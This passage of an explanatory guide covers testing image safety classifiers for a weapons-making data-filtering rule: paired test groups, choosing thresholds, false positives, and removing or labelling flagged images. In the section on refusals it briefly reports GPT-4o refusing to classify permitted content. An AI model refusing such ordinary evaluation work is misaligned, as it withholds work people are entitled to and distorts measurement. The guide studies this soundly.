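The ordinary workshop photograph belongs in a different group when a caption reveals what the person is making, so running the classifier on it with and without the caption tests whether the classifier uses captions at all. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses the same idea in a benchmark that keeps a picture fixed and changes a word or two of the text. One picture shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and a question about where to stand becomes unsafe when "behind" is changed to "beyond".

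The next table shows why the groups need separate scores. Its counts are made up and describe a classifier that has learned to detect weapons but not instructions for making them.

| Group | Images | Flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon shown, with instructions | 180 | 171 | 171 |
| Weapon shown, no instructions | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| No weapon shown, with instructions | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| No weapon shown, no instructions | 760 | 15 | 745 |
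| **Total** | **1,000** | **225** | **919** |

The classifier flags 95% of the harmless weapon pictures and misses 95% of the instructions that don't show a weapon. Its overall results still look respectable, with 92% accuracy, 86% recall and a false positive rate of under 7%, because those two groups make up only 6% of the test. If all four groups counted equally, its accuracy would be 51%, which is about chance.

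Two numbers summarise what the classifier responds to:

instruction effect = average difference in flag rate between pictures with and without instructions

weapon effect = average difference in flag rate between pictures with and without a weapon

The curator calculates the instruction effect by comparing flag rates with and without instructions, separately for pictures that show a weapon and pictures that don't, then averaging the two differences. In the example, the classifier flags 95% of pictures that show a weapon, with or without instructions. When no weapon is visible, it flags 5% of pictures with instructions and 2% of those without. The instruction effect is therefore (0 + 3) ÷ 2, or 1.5 percentage points. The weapon effect, calculated the same way, is 91.5 points. A classifier that follows the weapons-making rule should have a large instruction effect and a weapon effect near zero.

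The test is harder when each unsafe image is paired with a safe one that differs only in the unsafe feature. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, built 1,510 such pairs by editing unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's dataset. They tested eight general vision-language models, and the best was 73% accurate. The most common error was to call both pictures in a pair safe. GPT-4o caught 39% of the unsafe pictures in the pairs, compared with 46% in a balanced sample of LlavaGuard's original data. For the four open models the team checked, the pairs were generally harder at any threshold, so adjusting the threshold would not have solved the problem.

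For weapons-making, edited drawings like those suggested for fine-tuning can serve as pairs, but people should check every one. In *SafetyPairs*, 72% of the edits failed an automatic check, and human reviewers rejected 23% of the rest.

Each group also needs enough images for a reliable result. If a classifier catches 16 of 20 instruction images, its true recall could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. A few hundred images in each of the three smaller groups should be enough, and harmless stand-ins can replace some of the real instructions. The group with neither weapons nor instructions needs tens of thousands of images, because it represents nearly the whole corpus and even a tiny error rate would affect many images.

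### Choosing a threshold

The lowest false positive rate that Chi and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 Vision was 1.6%, on chat replies. At that rate, a billion images would produce about 16 million false flags. Checking them at ten seconds per image would take about 44,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 22 people. If the corpus contained 100,000 violating images and the classifier caught 92% of them, only about one flag in 175 would be correct.

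A classifier that returns a score gives the curator some control over this. The numbers below are again made up, for a dataset of a billion images, 100,000 of which violate the rule.

| Score needed for a flag | Recall | False positive rate | False flags | Violating images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 1.6% | 16 million | 5,000 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 0.4% | 4 million | 10,000 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.05% | 500,000 | 25,000 |
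| 0.95 | 50% | 0.005% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches 15,000 more violating images but adds 3.5 million false flags, or about 233 for each extra catch. That rate is terrible if people have to review every flag, but it may be acceptable if the curator removes flagged images automatically, since 4 million images are only 0.4% of the corpus.

The threshold has to come from the curator's own data. For example, NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* describes a tool that scores images from 0 to 1 for explicit content, and a cut-off that works well for that score tells a curator nothing about a weapons-making score. One way to set the threshold is:

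1. Run the classifier on a random sample of perhaps 100,000 images from the corpus. They don't need labels, because nearly all of them will be harmless.
2. Decide how many flags the project can handle. If the limit is 500,000 in a billion, that is 0.05%, or 50 images in the sample.
3. Set the threshold so that it flags the 50 highest-scoring images.
4. Measure recall at that threshold on the test images that contain instructions, with separate figures for those that show a weapon and those that don't.
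5. If recall is too low, improve the classifier or make room for more flags.

The curator should use half of the test images for these steps and keep the other half for a final measurement, because a threshold will look slightly better than it is on the images used to choose it.

An average false positive rate can also hide losses concentrated in one type of image. Suppose 1% of the corpus, or 10 million images, are technical drawings. If 3 million of the 4 million false positives at a threshold of 0.50 are technical drawings, false positives would remove 30% of the technical drawings but only 0.4% of all images. The rate is therefore worth measuring separately for patents, repair manuals, museum collections and news photographs.

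### Signs that the classifier isn't following the rule

Some failures are visible in the output of a trial run, even without labels:

- **The flags follow visible weapons.** If a page of the 100 highest-scoring images shows mostly rifles, soldiers and film posters, the classifier is detecting weapons. A high weapon effect in the four-group test confirms it.
- **The rationales repeat the old policy.** A rationale that mentions "substance abuse" or "intent to promote violence" when the new rule contains neither phrase suggests that the model is applying the policy from its training. A text search over a few thousand rationales will find these quickly.
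- **The labels stay the same when the rule is reversed.** The two-rule furniture test works with weapons too. If few labels change under a rule that permits instructions and forbids weapons on display, rewriting the rule won't help.
- **A score is exactly zero for every image.** The classifier probably never evaluated that category, as happens with the text-only categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint.
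- **The model refuses or returns an incomplete answer.** The script should count these separately, because they are neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

How a script handles refusals can change the results a lot. In tests by Chi and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify content, and they counted each refusal as "unsafe". Refusals may therefore account for some of its 48.5% false positive rate on users' messages. In a corpus, counting refusals as "safe" would be worse than counting them as "unsafe".

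A few artificial images can show what the classifier is reacting to. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tests models with no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful image, and text in standard, handwritten and poster styles. If a classifier flags a blank image under the weapons-making rule, it must be reacting to the words in the prompt. If it flags printed furniture instructions under a no-furniture rule but passes the same words in handwriting, it will probably miss handwritten notes about weapons too.

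### Removing, reviewing or labelling flagged images

Automatically removing every flagged image takes the least work. In *No Safe Dose*, removing the 96,000 flagged images had no measurable effect on the generator's general picture quality. But those measurements would hardly detect the loss of something as specific as museum photographs of rifles, so they don't show that false alarms are harmless.

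Later training may also reduce the benefit of removing images. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their generators on about 3,000 attractive pictures that the four classifiers had labeled safe. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on filtered data, and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the unfiltered one. The gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3. Developers should repeat their safety tests after any later training, even on harmless data.

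When an image comes from a web page, the curator has to decide how much of the page to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can lose good data. Similarly, removing a long history article because of one detailed weapon drawing would lose the rest of the article. Removing just the drawing keeps the article, but a text filter should then check whether the surrounding paragraphs contain the same instructions.

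Curators should record each removed image's identifier and score, the wording of the rule and the version of the model, so that they can restore images if the rule turns out to be wrong. For confirmed weapons-making instructions, keeping only the identifier and a fingerprint of the file is safer than keeping the images, and is enough to remove exact copies.

Human review costs much more than automatic removal, but it can save harmless images that would otherwise be lost. Reviewers should not see the classifier's label before giving their own, and their batches should include some images that the classifier passed, so that they can't assume every image is a violation. General reviewers can clear images that the classifier obviously flagged by mistake, such as museum photographs, and leave the remaining drawings to specialists.

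Labelling keeps the image in the corpus and attaches a marker to it. Rathi and Radford mention, for example, putting a special token before toxic text so that the model learns to associate the two. This works poorly for weapons-making instructions because the model still learns them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a more promising use of labels. During training, the method concentrates what the model learns from labelled data in a set of parameters that the developer can later delete. One training run then produces two models, one with the hazardous knowledge and one without. The experiments tested removing knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles from language models with only 64 million and 254 million parameters, so relying on the method for images in a large model would be premature.

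The developer can use a simpler label, "undecided," for doubtful images and leave them out of the first training run. If specialists later clear them, the developer can add them to the next run. Delaying most pictures does little harm, because a training set of a billion images is usually large enough without a few hundred thousand of them for a while.
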